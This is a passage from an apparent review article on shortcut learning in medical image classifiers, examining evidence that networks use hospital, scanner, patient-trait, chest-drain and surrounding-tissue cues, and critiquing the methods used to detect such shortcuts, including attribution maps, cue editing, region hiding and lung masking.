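In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), the journal version of the pneumonia study described above, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 737 of 771 from Indiana. In the features that their networks extracted from the images, the hospital system accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did.

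To find which parts of an X-ray reveal its hospital, Zech and colleagues divided the network's view of each image into a grid of 49 cells. On average, about 36 cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The corners, where technicians place the metal side marker, had an especially strong influence. Zech and colleagues conclude that most parts of an X-ray carry traces of the hospital, perhaps from image processing or compression. The grid may exaggerate how widespread these traces are, because each cell in the network's last layer draws on a much wider area of the image than its own square. A cell over the lung can therefore respond to a letter in the corner.

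The earlier experiment, not these results, is the evidence that a pneumonia classifier uses the hospital. In that experiment, Zech and colleagues varied the rate of pneumonia at each hospital system in the training data. When the NIH had more pneumonia than Mount Sinai (9.9% versus 0.1%), the internal score also rose but the Indiana score didn't. The AUC was 0.849 on the two hospital systems used for training and 0.683 in Indiana. The effect therefore doesn't depend on Mount Sinai's patients being sicker.

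Shortcut learning could lead to many false alarms in screening. Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and set the threshold for each test so that it caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network then raised a false alarm for 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled data from those two hospitals, and for 77% of those from Indiana. The pooled figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from, since the false-alarm rate was 55% within Mount Sinai and 77% within the NIH.

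Shrinking X-rays to the size that standard networks accept may make shortcut learning more likely. Zech and colleagues shrank theirs to 224 by 224 pixels, and they warn that this can remove fine signs of disease. A large metal letter is more likely to stay visible than a faint shadow in the lung.

Differences between scanners can have the same effect within one collection. Pedersen and colleagues took X-rays from a Spanish hospital that used two makes of machine, and trained simple classifiers on the features that the medical model MedCLIP extracted from them. In the training set, 219 of the 248 X-rays with a collapsed lung came from Philips machines and the other 29 from Imaging Dynamics machines. The X-rays without a collapsed lung were split almost evenly between the two.

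The resulting classifier had an AUC of 0.875 overall, but 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the others. Because the overall AUC was higher than the AUC in either group, the classifier seems to have gained by telling the groups apart, as the pooled pneumonia network did. For an enlarged heart, which was about equally common in both groups, the overall AUC of 0.905 was between the two groups' AUCs of 0.893 and 0.917.

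Together, these figures suggest that the classifier used the make of machine when it helped to predict the label. The evidence is weak, though, because the test set contained only four patients with a collapsed lung whose images came from Imaging Dynamics machines. Those machines' images also have an "R" in the corner, so the classifier could have been using the letter rather than anything about the scanner.

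### The patient's age, sex and position

Some cues are real facts about the patient or how the X-ray was taken. DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks to predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and others to predict whether the beam had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Both worked well on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Networks can therefore detect sex and beam direction almost anywhere, unlike the style of a hospital's side marker.

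Testing a classifier on external data can miss a shortcut that also works on that data. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the training data and the external data, a classifier that uses sex will score above chance on both. DeGrave and colleagues also found that patient position differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in their two datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, since half of it disappeared on external data and part of the rest could come from cues such as sex and position.

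That conclusion is reasonable for position, because moving the shoulders changed the output. It is less secure for sex, because they showed that a network can detect a patient's sex, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers did so or how much it would have helped their predictions.

Whether using such a trait is a fault depends on what the doctor expects from the classifier. DeGrave gives the example of a system that classifies someone as elderly and therefore rates COVID-19 as more likely. The association may be real, but a doctor would take the result as evidence from the lungs. A doctor who already knows the patient's age would count age twice.

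Age was a much cruder cue in some early COVID-19 research. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list more than ten studies in which the X-rays of pneumonia or healthy lungs came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate the two classes by the size of the rib cage. Ben Ahmed and colleagues think these networks probably did so, but did not test them. A high score on such data is poor evidence that a network can recognise COVID-19, even if it has learned something about the disease.

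### Signs of treatment

The chest drain is the best-known treatment cue, and a radiologist discovered it by reviewing a classifier's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that many of the collapsed lungs the classifier missed were in patients without a drain. When they labelled the test images for drains and measured the two groups separately, the classifier's positive results were right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% for those without.

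In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with different data. They trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on CheXpert and NIH images. Two data science students labelled the drains in the CheXpert images and discarded any image they could not agree on. The labels for the NIH images came from the radiologist in the earlier study.

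| Classifier and test images | AUC, all | AUC, with drain | AUC, without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues: trained and tested on NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues: trained and tested on CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues: trained on CheXpert, tested on NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pedersen and colleagues: MedCLIP features, trained and tested on NIH | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

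In the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, none of the patients without a collapsed lung had a drain. A program that detected only drains would therefore have an AUC of 1.0 for the patients with drains and 0.5 for those without. On CheXpert, the networks' AUCs were 0.85 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, so they must have learned a lot about collapsed lungs and were far from fully using the drains.

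More training data did little to close the gap. With 4,000 training images, the networks scored higher for patients with drains than for those without, by 0.104 on CheXpert and 0.171 on the NIH images. With 24,000, scores improved for both groups, but the differences were still 0.080 and 0.156. One would expect this if drains are as common in the extra images as in the first ones.

The drain also remained useful at the new hospital. Performance was lower on the NIH images than on CheXpert for both groups, but it fell more for patients without drains. Someone who saw only the score of 0.81 for patients with drains might think the network had adapted quite well.

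All these studies compare different patients, so they don't prove that the drain itself caused the higher scores. Patients with a drain may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see, or smaller ones, since a drain lets the lung expand again. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels in public X-ray collections belong to images taken after treatment. If the lung has already recovered, the drain may be the only visible reason for the label, and a network would then have to use the drain to predict the label correctly. Adding or erasing a drain without changing anything else in the X-ray would be a more direct test.

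The small gap for MedCLIP doesn't show that it ignores drains, because a classifier could rely heavily on them and still show no gap in this test. Pedersen and colleagues compared patients with and without a collapsed lung within each group, and in the group where everyone has a drain, looking for one doesn't help a classifier decide who has a collapsed lung. By their labels, 46% of the patients without a collapsed lung had a drain.

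Comparing the overall score with the scores for patients with and without drains is more informative, as it was for the scanners. Drains were more common among patients with a collapsed lung than among those without one (63% against 46%), so a classifier that relied heavily on drains should do better overall than within either group. MedCLIP's overall AUC was 0.839, no higher than the 0.840 for patients with drains. This gives little reason to think drains had a large effect, although errors in the drain labels could have hidden one.

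Other medical models that learn from images and text also do better when a drain is present. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Sourget and colleagues, who found this in six CLIP-type models. The models were tested without further training on the task, so the advantage seems to come from what they had learned before. The study again compares different patients, so it can't separate the effect of the drain from that of disease severity.

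Metal implants raise a similar problem in X-rays of bones and joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network that separated normal from abnormal images. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with implants or other hardware, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for images with joint degeneration. Only 11% of the abnormal images contained hardware, so a network can easily recognise a cue even when it is uncommon. The labels counted hardware as abnormal, so the network was right to use it here. But hardware would be a poor cue for finding injuries that no doctor had yet treated.

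## How can one tell that a classifier relies on a shortcut?

A test for shortcuts compares a classifier's behaviour under two conditions, and it is stronger when little besides the suspected shortcut differs between them. Images from a new hospital differ from the training images in many ways, so a lower score on them is weak evidence for any particular shortcut. If the classifier's output changes between two copies of an X-ray that differ only in the side marker, little other than the marker could explain the change.

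The main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are external tests, comparisons of patients with and without the cue, attribution maps, editing the cue, and hiding the region of interest. Hiding the region ranks highest because it can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but on its own it usually tests the data rather than a particular classifier.

### External tests

A lower score on an external test shows that something the classifier relied on works less well at the new source, but does not show what it was. The disease may be milder there, or the radiologists may label it differently, and either would lower the score of even a classifier that used only the lungs.

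A classifier that scores equally well on images from a new source may still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. Suppose that at two hospitals, 60% of patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, compared with 5% of the others. Across all pairs of one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, a classifier that detects only drains scores the patient with the collapsed lung higher in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of pairs and ties in another 41%. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.775 at both hospitals, so the external test shows no drop even though the classifier ignores the lungs. Among untreated patients, its AUC would be 0.5, because none of them would have a drain.

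A test on images from another source can detect a shortcut only if the cue's relation to the label differs between the two sources. Researchers can create this difference themselves. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled 3,466 pictures of skin lesions by hand for seven artefacts, including dark corners, hair, rulers and ink. They then built "trap sets", in which the artefacts are associated with cancer in the training images and with harmless lesions in the test images. A network that learns to use the artefacts does badly on these test images.

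But sorting the images this way also strengthens the correlation in the training data. A bad result therefore shows that a network can learn these artefacts, but not that a network trained on the original collection learned them. In the original images, none of the seven artefacts was strongly correlated with cancer.

### Patients with and without the cue

Researchers who know which images contain the cue can measure the classifier's performance on those images separately, as several groups did for chest drains. But any difference in performance may arise because patients with drains had larger collapses. Researchers can rule out that explanation by looking only at patients without a collapsed lung. If the drain raises the classifier's output, false alarms should be more common among those who have one. Even then, patients with drains may have other illnesses that affect the result.

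Someone first has to suspect a particular cue, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* describes several ways to find candidates. Reviewers can label likely subgroups in advance, which is slow and limited to what they already know. They can look for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, which depends on their skill at noticing one. Software can also cluster the images by the features a network extracts, but this finds only subgroups that those features separate.

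In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues extended the comparison between patients with and without drains to the layers of MedCLIP. The part of MedCLIP that processes images has 16 successive blocks. They froze it and attached 17 linear probes, one after each block and one at the end. Each probe is a one-layer classifier that predicts the disease from the features available at that point. Its confidence is the distance of its output from 0.5.

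Boland and colleagues had earlier added artificial shortcuts to images. Noise across the whole image affected confidence in the early layers, while a red square affected it in the later ones. A drain is a local object like the square, so Pedersen and colleagues expected its effect to appear late. As they expected, confidence stayed low and stable until the thirteenth block. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 for the others.

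They interpret this pattern as consistent with a local shortcut, but the evidence is weak. The network's confidence rose for patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, and a drain can't explain the rise in patients who had none. The edge of a collapsed lung is also a local detail, so a network that recognised the disease properly might well produce the same curve.

The final probe's AUCs, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, are also inconclusive because the drain labels were unreliable. Another network had supplied the labels for patients without a collapsed lung.

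The scanner comparison has a similar problem. Confidence rose at the third block, as one would expect for a cue spread across the image, but one scanner group had only four patients with the disease.

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the cue instead of the disease, but experiments in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* show that this is a poor test of reliance. One network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays in which the patient's sex almost always matched the label. A probe could predict sex from that network's features with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was nearly as high, at 0.909, for a network trained on balanced data, even though that network was much more accurate for patients who didn't fit the shortcut.

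### Attribution maps

An attribution map that highlights a side marker suggests that the classifier uses it, and the map can draw attention to cues that nobody suspected. It can also be wrong. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that some attribution methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights.

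Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the evidence lies. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the classifier is responding to the disease or to a drain that crosses the lung. Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between how well a classifier's maps stay inside the right region and how well it performs on new data. People also tend to inspect maps one image at a time, which makes it easy to pick striking examples.

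OSCAR, the method that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduced in December 2025, turns attribution maps into a statistical test on a whole dataset. It needs three networks:

- the classifier under test, for example one that detects fluid around the lungs;
- a network that predicts the suspected cue, such as the patient's sex;
- a reference network that detects the same disease but learned from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes.

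Software divides each map into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and takes each block's median rank over all the test images. Each network then has a single ranking of the blocks. If the tested classifier uses sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's more closely than the disease alone would explain. The partial correlation measures this:

ρ = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √[(1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)],

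where *r* is the correlation between two rankings, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for the tested classifier, the sex predictor and the reference network. If *r*₁₂ is 0.8, *r*₁₃ is 0.6 and *r*₂₃ is 0.5, ρ is 0.72. If *r*₁₂ were only 0.3, ρ would be zero, because the reference network would account for all of the similarity.

The developers tested OSCAR on networks they had trained to take a shortcut, using data in which 99.5% of the images fitted the shortcut. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, and between 0.85 and 0.97 for photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. When the developers gradually raised the share of images that didn't fit the shortcut to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose at the same time, as expected if the networks were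 relying less on the shortcut.

Reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to the cue raised one network's worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps gave no consistent gain. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because it comes from changing the classifier's computation. For the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell slightly in another. The traces of a patient's sex may be too spread out in an X-ray for this method to work.

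OSCAR can reveal cues that people can't see, but someone still has to name and label them. It also needs aligned images and enough balanced data for the reference network. A high correlation means that two networks use the same places in the images, but they may use different evidence there.

Kang and colleagues make their maps by removing parts of the image. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, here 196, and processes them as a list, so it can run with one missing. A patch's influence is the classifier's confidence in the correct class with the whole image minus its confidence without that patch. Their score is the largest influence outside the hand-drawn box around the object divided by the largest influence inside it. A score above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

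Kang and colleagues tested three transformers with the same architecture on ImageNet. One was trained with labels, and the other two had first learned from unlabelled images. For images that all three classified correctly, their average scores were 0.64, 0.35 and 0.68 respectively. For images that at least one got wrong, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, in the same order. The training method therefore seems to affect how much a network uses the surroundings. Some of the high scores came from watermarks. The method also picked out breast X-rays in which the influential patches lay in fatty tissue outside the breast, but Kang and colleagues showed only selected examples and did not test whether the tissue caused any errors.

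A score can be high even when the classifier does not rely on a shortcut. Among correctly classified images, ping-pong balls had an average score of 4.83, because the ball may fill only one patch, so the network has to rely on the rest of the scene. In a picture of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few plants, so the rest of the field counted as background.

The score is also biased upward for small objects. If a box covers 20 of the 196 patches and the influences are pure noise, the largest influence will fall outside the box 90% of the time. A second score, which compares averages instead of maximums, avoids this bias. For the network trained with labels, the average-based score fell from 0.64 to 0.37 as the boxes shrank, while the maximum-based score rose from 0.51 to 0.88.

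The method can also miss shortcuts. If a letter covers several patches, removing one may change little because the classifier can still recognize the letter from the others. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against images with known spurious features.

### Editing the cue

The most direct test of a particular classifier is to add or remove the cue and change nothing else. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping side markers, and Winkler and colleagues by adding scale bars to pictures of moles. If the output changes, the cause is the edit and not a difference between patients.

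However, the edit may itself add a new feature. When black pixels replace a marker, a network may respond to them rather than to the loss of the marker, which researchers call missingness bias. Kang and colleagues give examples in which a standard image network mistook a partly masked panda for a soccer ball and a partly masked bird for a crossword puzzle. Vision transformers that left out the masked patches still classified the same pictures correctly. For networks that can't leave out patches, a good control is to make edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

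An output that stays the same is harder to interpret. If both a letter and the scanner's noise identify the hospital, erasing the letter may not change the output, because the classifier can still identify the hospital from the noise. Adding the letter to an image from another hospital might still have an effect. The test should also cover a representative set of patients, not just a few striking images.

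### Hiding the region of interest

Editing an image can only test for a cue that someone has thought of, while hiding the region of interest can also detect cues that no one has thought of. If a network still predicts the label when the lesion or the lungs are hidden, something else in the image must carry information about the label.

Researchers usually hide the lesion in both the training and the test images, because a network that has never seen a large black shape may respond to the shape itself. But this means retraining the network, which then has to use whatever is left, whereas the original classifier could see the lesion and may have ignored its surroundings. A positive result therefore shows that the data contain a shortcut (or a real sign outside the hidden region), but not how much the original classifier used it.

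Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid skin lesions in stages. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from the Atlas, a teaching collection. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Then they covered it with a rectangular box, which hid the border's shape but still showed the lesion's size. Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. At that stage, none of the features in doctors' standard checklists for melanoma should have been visible.

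In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues published the AUCs along with a new version of the experiment, in which they replaced everything around the lesion with the average training image so that all the pictures had the same background.

| What the network could see | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | ISIC, same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
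| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

The network still had an AUC of 0.711 with most of the image hidden. On entirely black images its AUC was 0.50, which is chance level, so the testing procedure itself was not producing the result.

The 2019 study also stresses that the network beat a benchmark of 0.67 from 157 German dermatologists. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, which makes the comparison less informative. It is troubling, however, that the network did so much better than guessing.

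An external test can miss a shortcut. With 70% of the image hidden, the network trained on ISIC scored 0.711 on ISIC and 0.715 on the Atlas, so whatever it was using was present in both collections.

The last column helps to separate the possible sources. When the lesion is covered and every background is the same, presumably only the box can differ between images. Its position and size could still carry information, because Bissoto and colleagues centred it on the lesion and enlarged it when the lesion didn't fit. The box alone would then account for an AUC of 0.598, and the visible surroundings for the rise to 0.711. The surroundings also seem to help when the lesion is visible, since replacing them lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815.

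The test did not show which cue the networks used. Networks could recognise the seven artefacts even with 90% of the pixels hidden, but each artefact correlated only modestly with cancer. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the networks combined several weak cues or, more probably, used differences in equipment and procedure too subtle for people to see.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify the source of an X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They shrank each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a central square of up to 300 pixels, which covered most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet, an early image network, to classify the images by which of four collections they came from. One collection held 144 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients, and most papers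 on the subject took their positive cases from it.

With the largest square, the AUCs for telling this collection from each of the others were between 0.928 and 0.993. So if a study took all its COVID-19 cases from this collection and its other patients from elsewhere, a network could score very well without learning anything about the disease. Adjusting the contrast and cropping the images differently hardly helped, and the AUCs stayed between 0.921 and 0.974.

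Maguolo and Nanni recommend that researchers report a baseline with the lungs hidden, so that readers can see how much of a score could have come from the rest of the image. They did not show that any published COVID-19 classifier relied on the rest of the image.

They also ran a fairer test, still with the lungs hidden, in which the patients without COVID-19 came from a collection the network had not seen. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection left out, and was lowest for X-rays of children. The network had apparently learned to recognise the two collections that supplied its training images of patients without COVID-19, and to classify anything unfamiliar as COVID-19.

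Region removal can also miss shortcuts, because it hides any spurious feature inside the region together with the disease. An AUC of 0.5 with the lungs covered would therefore not rule out reliance on a drain that crosses the lung.

### Real signs outside the region

Doctors may not know every sign of a disease, and the region of interest may leave out signs they do know. A network that succeeds without seeing that region could therefore be using a legitimate sign. The 2019 skin study described this as unlikely because no feature on the medical checklists remained visible. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues were more cautious and accepted that the skin around a lesion might hold useful information.

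The objection is stronger for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors mainly examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists* (2018) also lists signs next to the disc, including wasted tissue and thinning of the nerve fibre layer that spreads across the retina.

Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, used 13,551 photographs of the retina from a Belgian hospital, 9,541 of them for training and the rest for validation and testing. A network trained on whole images detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.94. A network retrained on images without the disc and a large area around it, a circle 60% as wide as the image, still reached 0.87. On REFUGE, a separate public collection of 1,200 images, the AUC was 0.87 with the whole image and 0.80 without the disc.

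They also measured how much retraining matters. In a related task, networks estimated the cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the disc that tends to increase with glaucoma. With the 60% circle removed, a retrained network explained 37% of the variation in this ratio, while the original network explained only 17%. Covering the region without retraining would therefore have made the rest of the retina look less informative than it is. For glaucoma detection, the AUCs of the retrained and original networks differed by at most 0.03.

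Hemelings and colleagues think that the networks detected subtle changes in the nerve-fibre layer. When the disc was missing, the attribution maps concentrated on the sectors above and below it, where this layer is thickest and where glaucoma most often does damage. Doctors accept thinning of this layer as a sign of glaucoma, so detecting it would be a legitimate use of the image.

Age is an alternative explanation. None of the patients under 20 had glaucoma, but 82% of those aged 80 or over did. Ranking patients by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78, calculated from the rates and sizes of all five age groups in the study. A network that could estimate age from the retina would therefore get much of the way to 0.87 without detecting any nerve damage. The REFUGE result doesn't rule this out, because age may predict glaucoma there too.

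Another result suggests that the networks had more than one source of information. When given only a central spot covering 1% of the image size, they learned almost nothing about the cup-to-disc ratio but still detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.67. The colour of the disc might be a real sign of damage, or the colour of the photograph might reveal the patient's age or the camera used.

Hemelings and colleagues call their evidence "irrefutable". It strongly supports the claim that the area outside the disc predicts the label, but is less secure evidence that the networks found glaucoma there. Comparing patients of the same age, photographed with the same camera, would be a better test. If the AUC stayed near 0.87, neither age nor the camera could explain it. Researchers could then compare the network's output with direct measurements of the nerve-fibre layer. They could also check whether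 the output changes when they edit that layer in the image, but not when they make edits of the same size elsewhere.

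## Does showing only the relevant region help in medical images?

If a network can predict the label with the lungs hidden, an obvious remedy is to show it only the lungs. It then can't use a letter printed in the corner of the X-ray.

Masking is hard to judge from scores on images like the training images. The score may fall because the network has lost a shortcut, which is the purpose of masking, or because it has lost real signs of disease. It may rise because the network now learns more about the disease, or because the mask itself has added a cue. Comparing masked and unmasked classifiers on external data is more informative. Researchers can also test directly whether a masked classifier still has access to the old cue or relies on it.

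### From X-ray to masked X-ray

The pipeline uses two networks. The first is a segmentation network, which marks each pixel as lung or not lung. A common design is the U-Net, which compresses the image to identify what it shows, then expands it to place the outline. It learns from X-rays on which people have outlined the lungs. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained a U-Net on the outlines they had and ran it on the rest of their images. They redrew the outlines it got wrong and repeated the process until they were satisfied.

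The usual measure of a mask's quality is the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

where *A* is the set of pixels in the network's mask and *B* the set in the reference mask. If each mask covers 10,000 pixels and they share 9,000, the coefficient is 0.9. The U-Net of Teixeira and colleagues reached 0.982. Other masks are much rougher. Motamed, Rogalla and Khalvati (2021), in *Data Augmentation Using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia*, segmented the lungs because the printed annotations in their COVID-19 dataset differed between the classes. Their coefficient was 0.835, although a radiologist had outlined 900 of the images by hand. For two masks of equal size, that means they disagree about roughly a sixth of the lung.

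Software then tidies the mask and usually enlarges it. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) made their masks with MedSAM, a general-purpose segmentation model for medical images, after further training on 204 chest X-rays. They trimmed 5 pixels off the edges, which removes stray specks, then widened the mask by 15 pixels to make a tight version and by 50 to make a loose one. Another option is to replace the outline with the smallest box that contains both lungs. The box hides the shape of the lungs and leaves the heart in view.

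Finally, the software multiplies each pixel by the mask's value at that point, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, so everything outside turns black. The second network, the classifier, trains on the resulting images. A new patient's X-ray has to go through the same steps, or the classifier will receive a kind of image it wasn't trained on.

### Tight and loose masks

A tight mask hides more of the spurious features but also more of the patient's anatomy. A mask that follows the lungs closely can remove the evidence of an enlarged heart, which lies between the lungs, or of fluid, which collects around their edges.

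Miao and colleagues measured how much masking reduced performance on 10,486 X-rays from the NIH collection. They trained two standard networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings: masses, nodules, pneumonia, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and scarring (fibrosis). They trained each network separately on full, tightly masked and loosely masked images, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

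| Average AUC | Full image | Tight mask | Loose mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, mean of five findings | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| DenseNet-121, mean of five findings | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| ResNet50, pneumonia only | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumonia only | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| ResNet50, "no finding" | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 |
| DenseNet-121, "no finding" | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.773 |

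Tight masks lowered the mean AUC by less than 0.01 and the pneumonia AUC by about 0.02. With loose masks, ResNet50's mean AUC did not differ significantly from its mean with full images. Miao and colleagues think that tight masks removed useful context around the edges and roots of the lungs, but the networks would also have scored lower if the masks had removed a shortcut. We can't tell these explanations apart, because the experiment included no external data and did not test whether the networks relied on any cue.

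The "no finding" score is 1 minus the highest of the five predicted probabilities, so it is high only when the network gives every finding a low probability. Loose masks significantly improved this score for ResNet50, and Miao and colleagues suggest using them for screening, where the aim is to pick out normal X-rays. However, the score fell slightly for DenseNet-121, so the gain may be specific to ResNet50 or due to chance.

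The random splits could also put different X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Miao and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because every version used the same splits. But a full X-ray contains more information that could identify the patient than a masked one, so this overlap may have favoured the full images.

*AnyCXR* (2025) reports a gain on the NIH collection instead. A classifier guided by segmented anatomy had a mean AUC of 0.823 over 14 findings, against 0.803 for one that used the raw X-rays. The gain was 0.034 for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, and less than 0.001 for nodules. The guided classifier may still have seen the rest of the image, so this may not be a result about masking. All these differences are also small, and the test images came from the same source as the training images, so they probably contain the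 same shortcuts.

### Does masking hide the source of the image?

Teixeira and colleagues found a much larger drop on pooled data. They collected 2,678 X-rays from eight sources and trained three networks to distinguish COVID-19, other lung disease and normal lungs. Their measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the network's positive answers that are right and *R* is the share of true cases it finds. The best F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.94 with full images and 0.83 with segmented lungs. For other lung disease the best score fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, and for normal lungs it stayed at 0.92. Results at home don't always go this way. *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) reports that segmentation improved both performance and generalisation.

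COVID-19 was also the class that a network could most easily recognise by its source. Of the 503 COVID-19 images, 418 came from one public collection, compiled by Joseph Cohen. A collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) supplied 2,000 of the other images and none of the COVID-19 images. Teixeira and colleagues suspected that the networks were using printed notes such as "AP Portable", which marks an X-ray from a bedside machine. The attribution maps for full images often highlighted the upper corners, where such notes usually appear.

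Teixeira and colleagues therefore trained the networks to identify the source of each X-ray instead of the disease. The average F1 score for the Cohen and RSNA collections was 0.93 with full images and 0.78 with segmented lungs. For the Cohen collection alone, one network's score fell from 0.89 to 0.65. They conclude that segmentation weakens the traces of the source but leaves a strong bias.

The evidence for the first part of this conclusion is better than the evidence for the second. A classifier that recognised COVID-19 perfectly, but used no other information from the images, could assign every COVID-19 image to Cohen and every other image to the RSNA. On the whole dataset, its F1 score would be 0.78 for Cohen and 0.96 for the RSNA, an average of 0.87. The networks given full images scored higher than that, so they probably detected the source. Those given only the lungs scored lower,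 and could have got their results from signs of the disease. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate source from disease. A fairer test would have measured how well the networks identified the source among patients with the same diagnosis.

They also argue that segmentation makes a classifier more reliable, even though its score is lower, because the attribution maps then concentrate on the lungs. Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, similarly use attribution maps to argue that lung segmentation is necessary for detecting COVID-19. The maps for full images are a useful warning, but those for masked images are much weaker evidence because everything outside the lungs is black.

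A map that concentrates on the right area also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using unmasked networks trained on the NIH collection. For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on a generous region around the lungs and heart. When they paired correct findings with wrong ones for DenseNet-121 at the NIH, the correct finding had the more concentrated map in only 48% of pairs, which is no better than chance. The network's confidence was higher for the correct finding in 65% of pairs. At two hospitals in Vietnam, the figures were 62% for the maps and 69% for confidence.

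### Five ways of masking the same images

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, compared masking the region with masking everything else. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 photographs of the retina from Chákṣu, a glaucoma dataset that contains images from three cameras. For the X-rays, they took lung masks from an existing public set and kept only those with an estimated Dice coefficient above 0.7. They then made five versions of every image:

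- the full image;
- the image with the region blacked out along its outline;
- the image with a box around the region blacked out;
- only the region, cut out along its outline;
- only the box around the region.

The relevant region was the lungs in the X-rays and the optic disc in the retinal photographs. They trained five DenseNet-121 networks on each version, using overlapping parts of the training data, and tested every network on all five versions.

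When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion (fluid around the lungs) was between 0.85 and 0.93 in all five versions. A network could therefore reach at least 0.85 from images that didn't show the lungs. For pneumonia, networks given only the area outside the box reached 0.74. Simple classifiers given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts alone don't explain the networks' success.

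Some of the remaining information may be legitimate, because fluid can show beyond the outline of the lungs. To test whether a person could diagnose these images, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience, three for each combination of condition and masking. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images with the lungs blacked out along the outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still in view.

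This supports the suspicion that the networks used something other than recognised signs of disease. But it is one reader's judgement, and that reader did not know the beam direction and found even some full images hard to interpret. Without a matching count for the full images, it is hard to tell how many of the 33 misses the masking caused.

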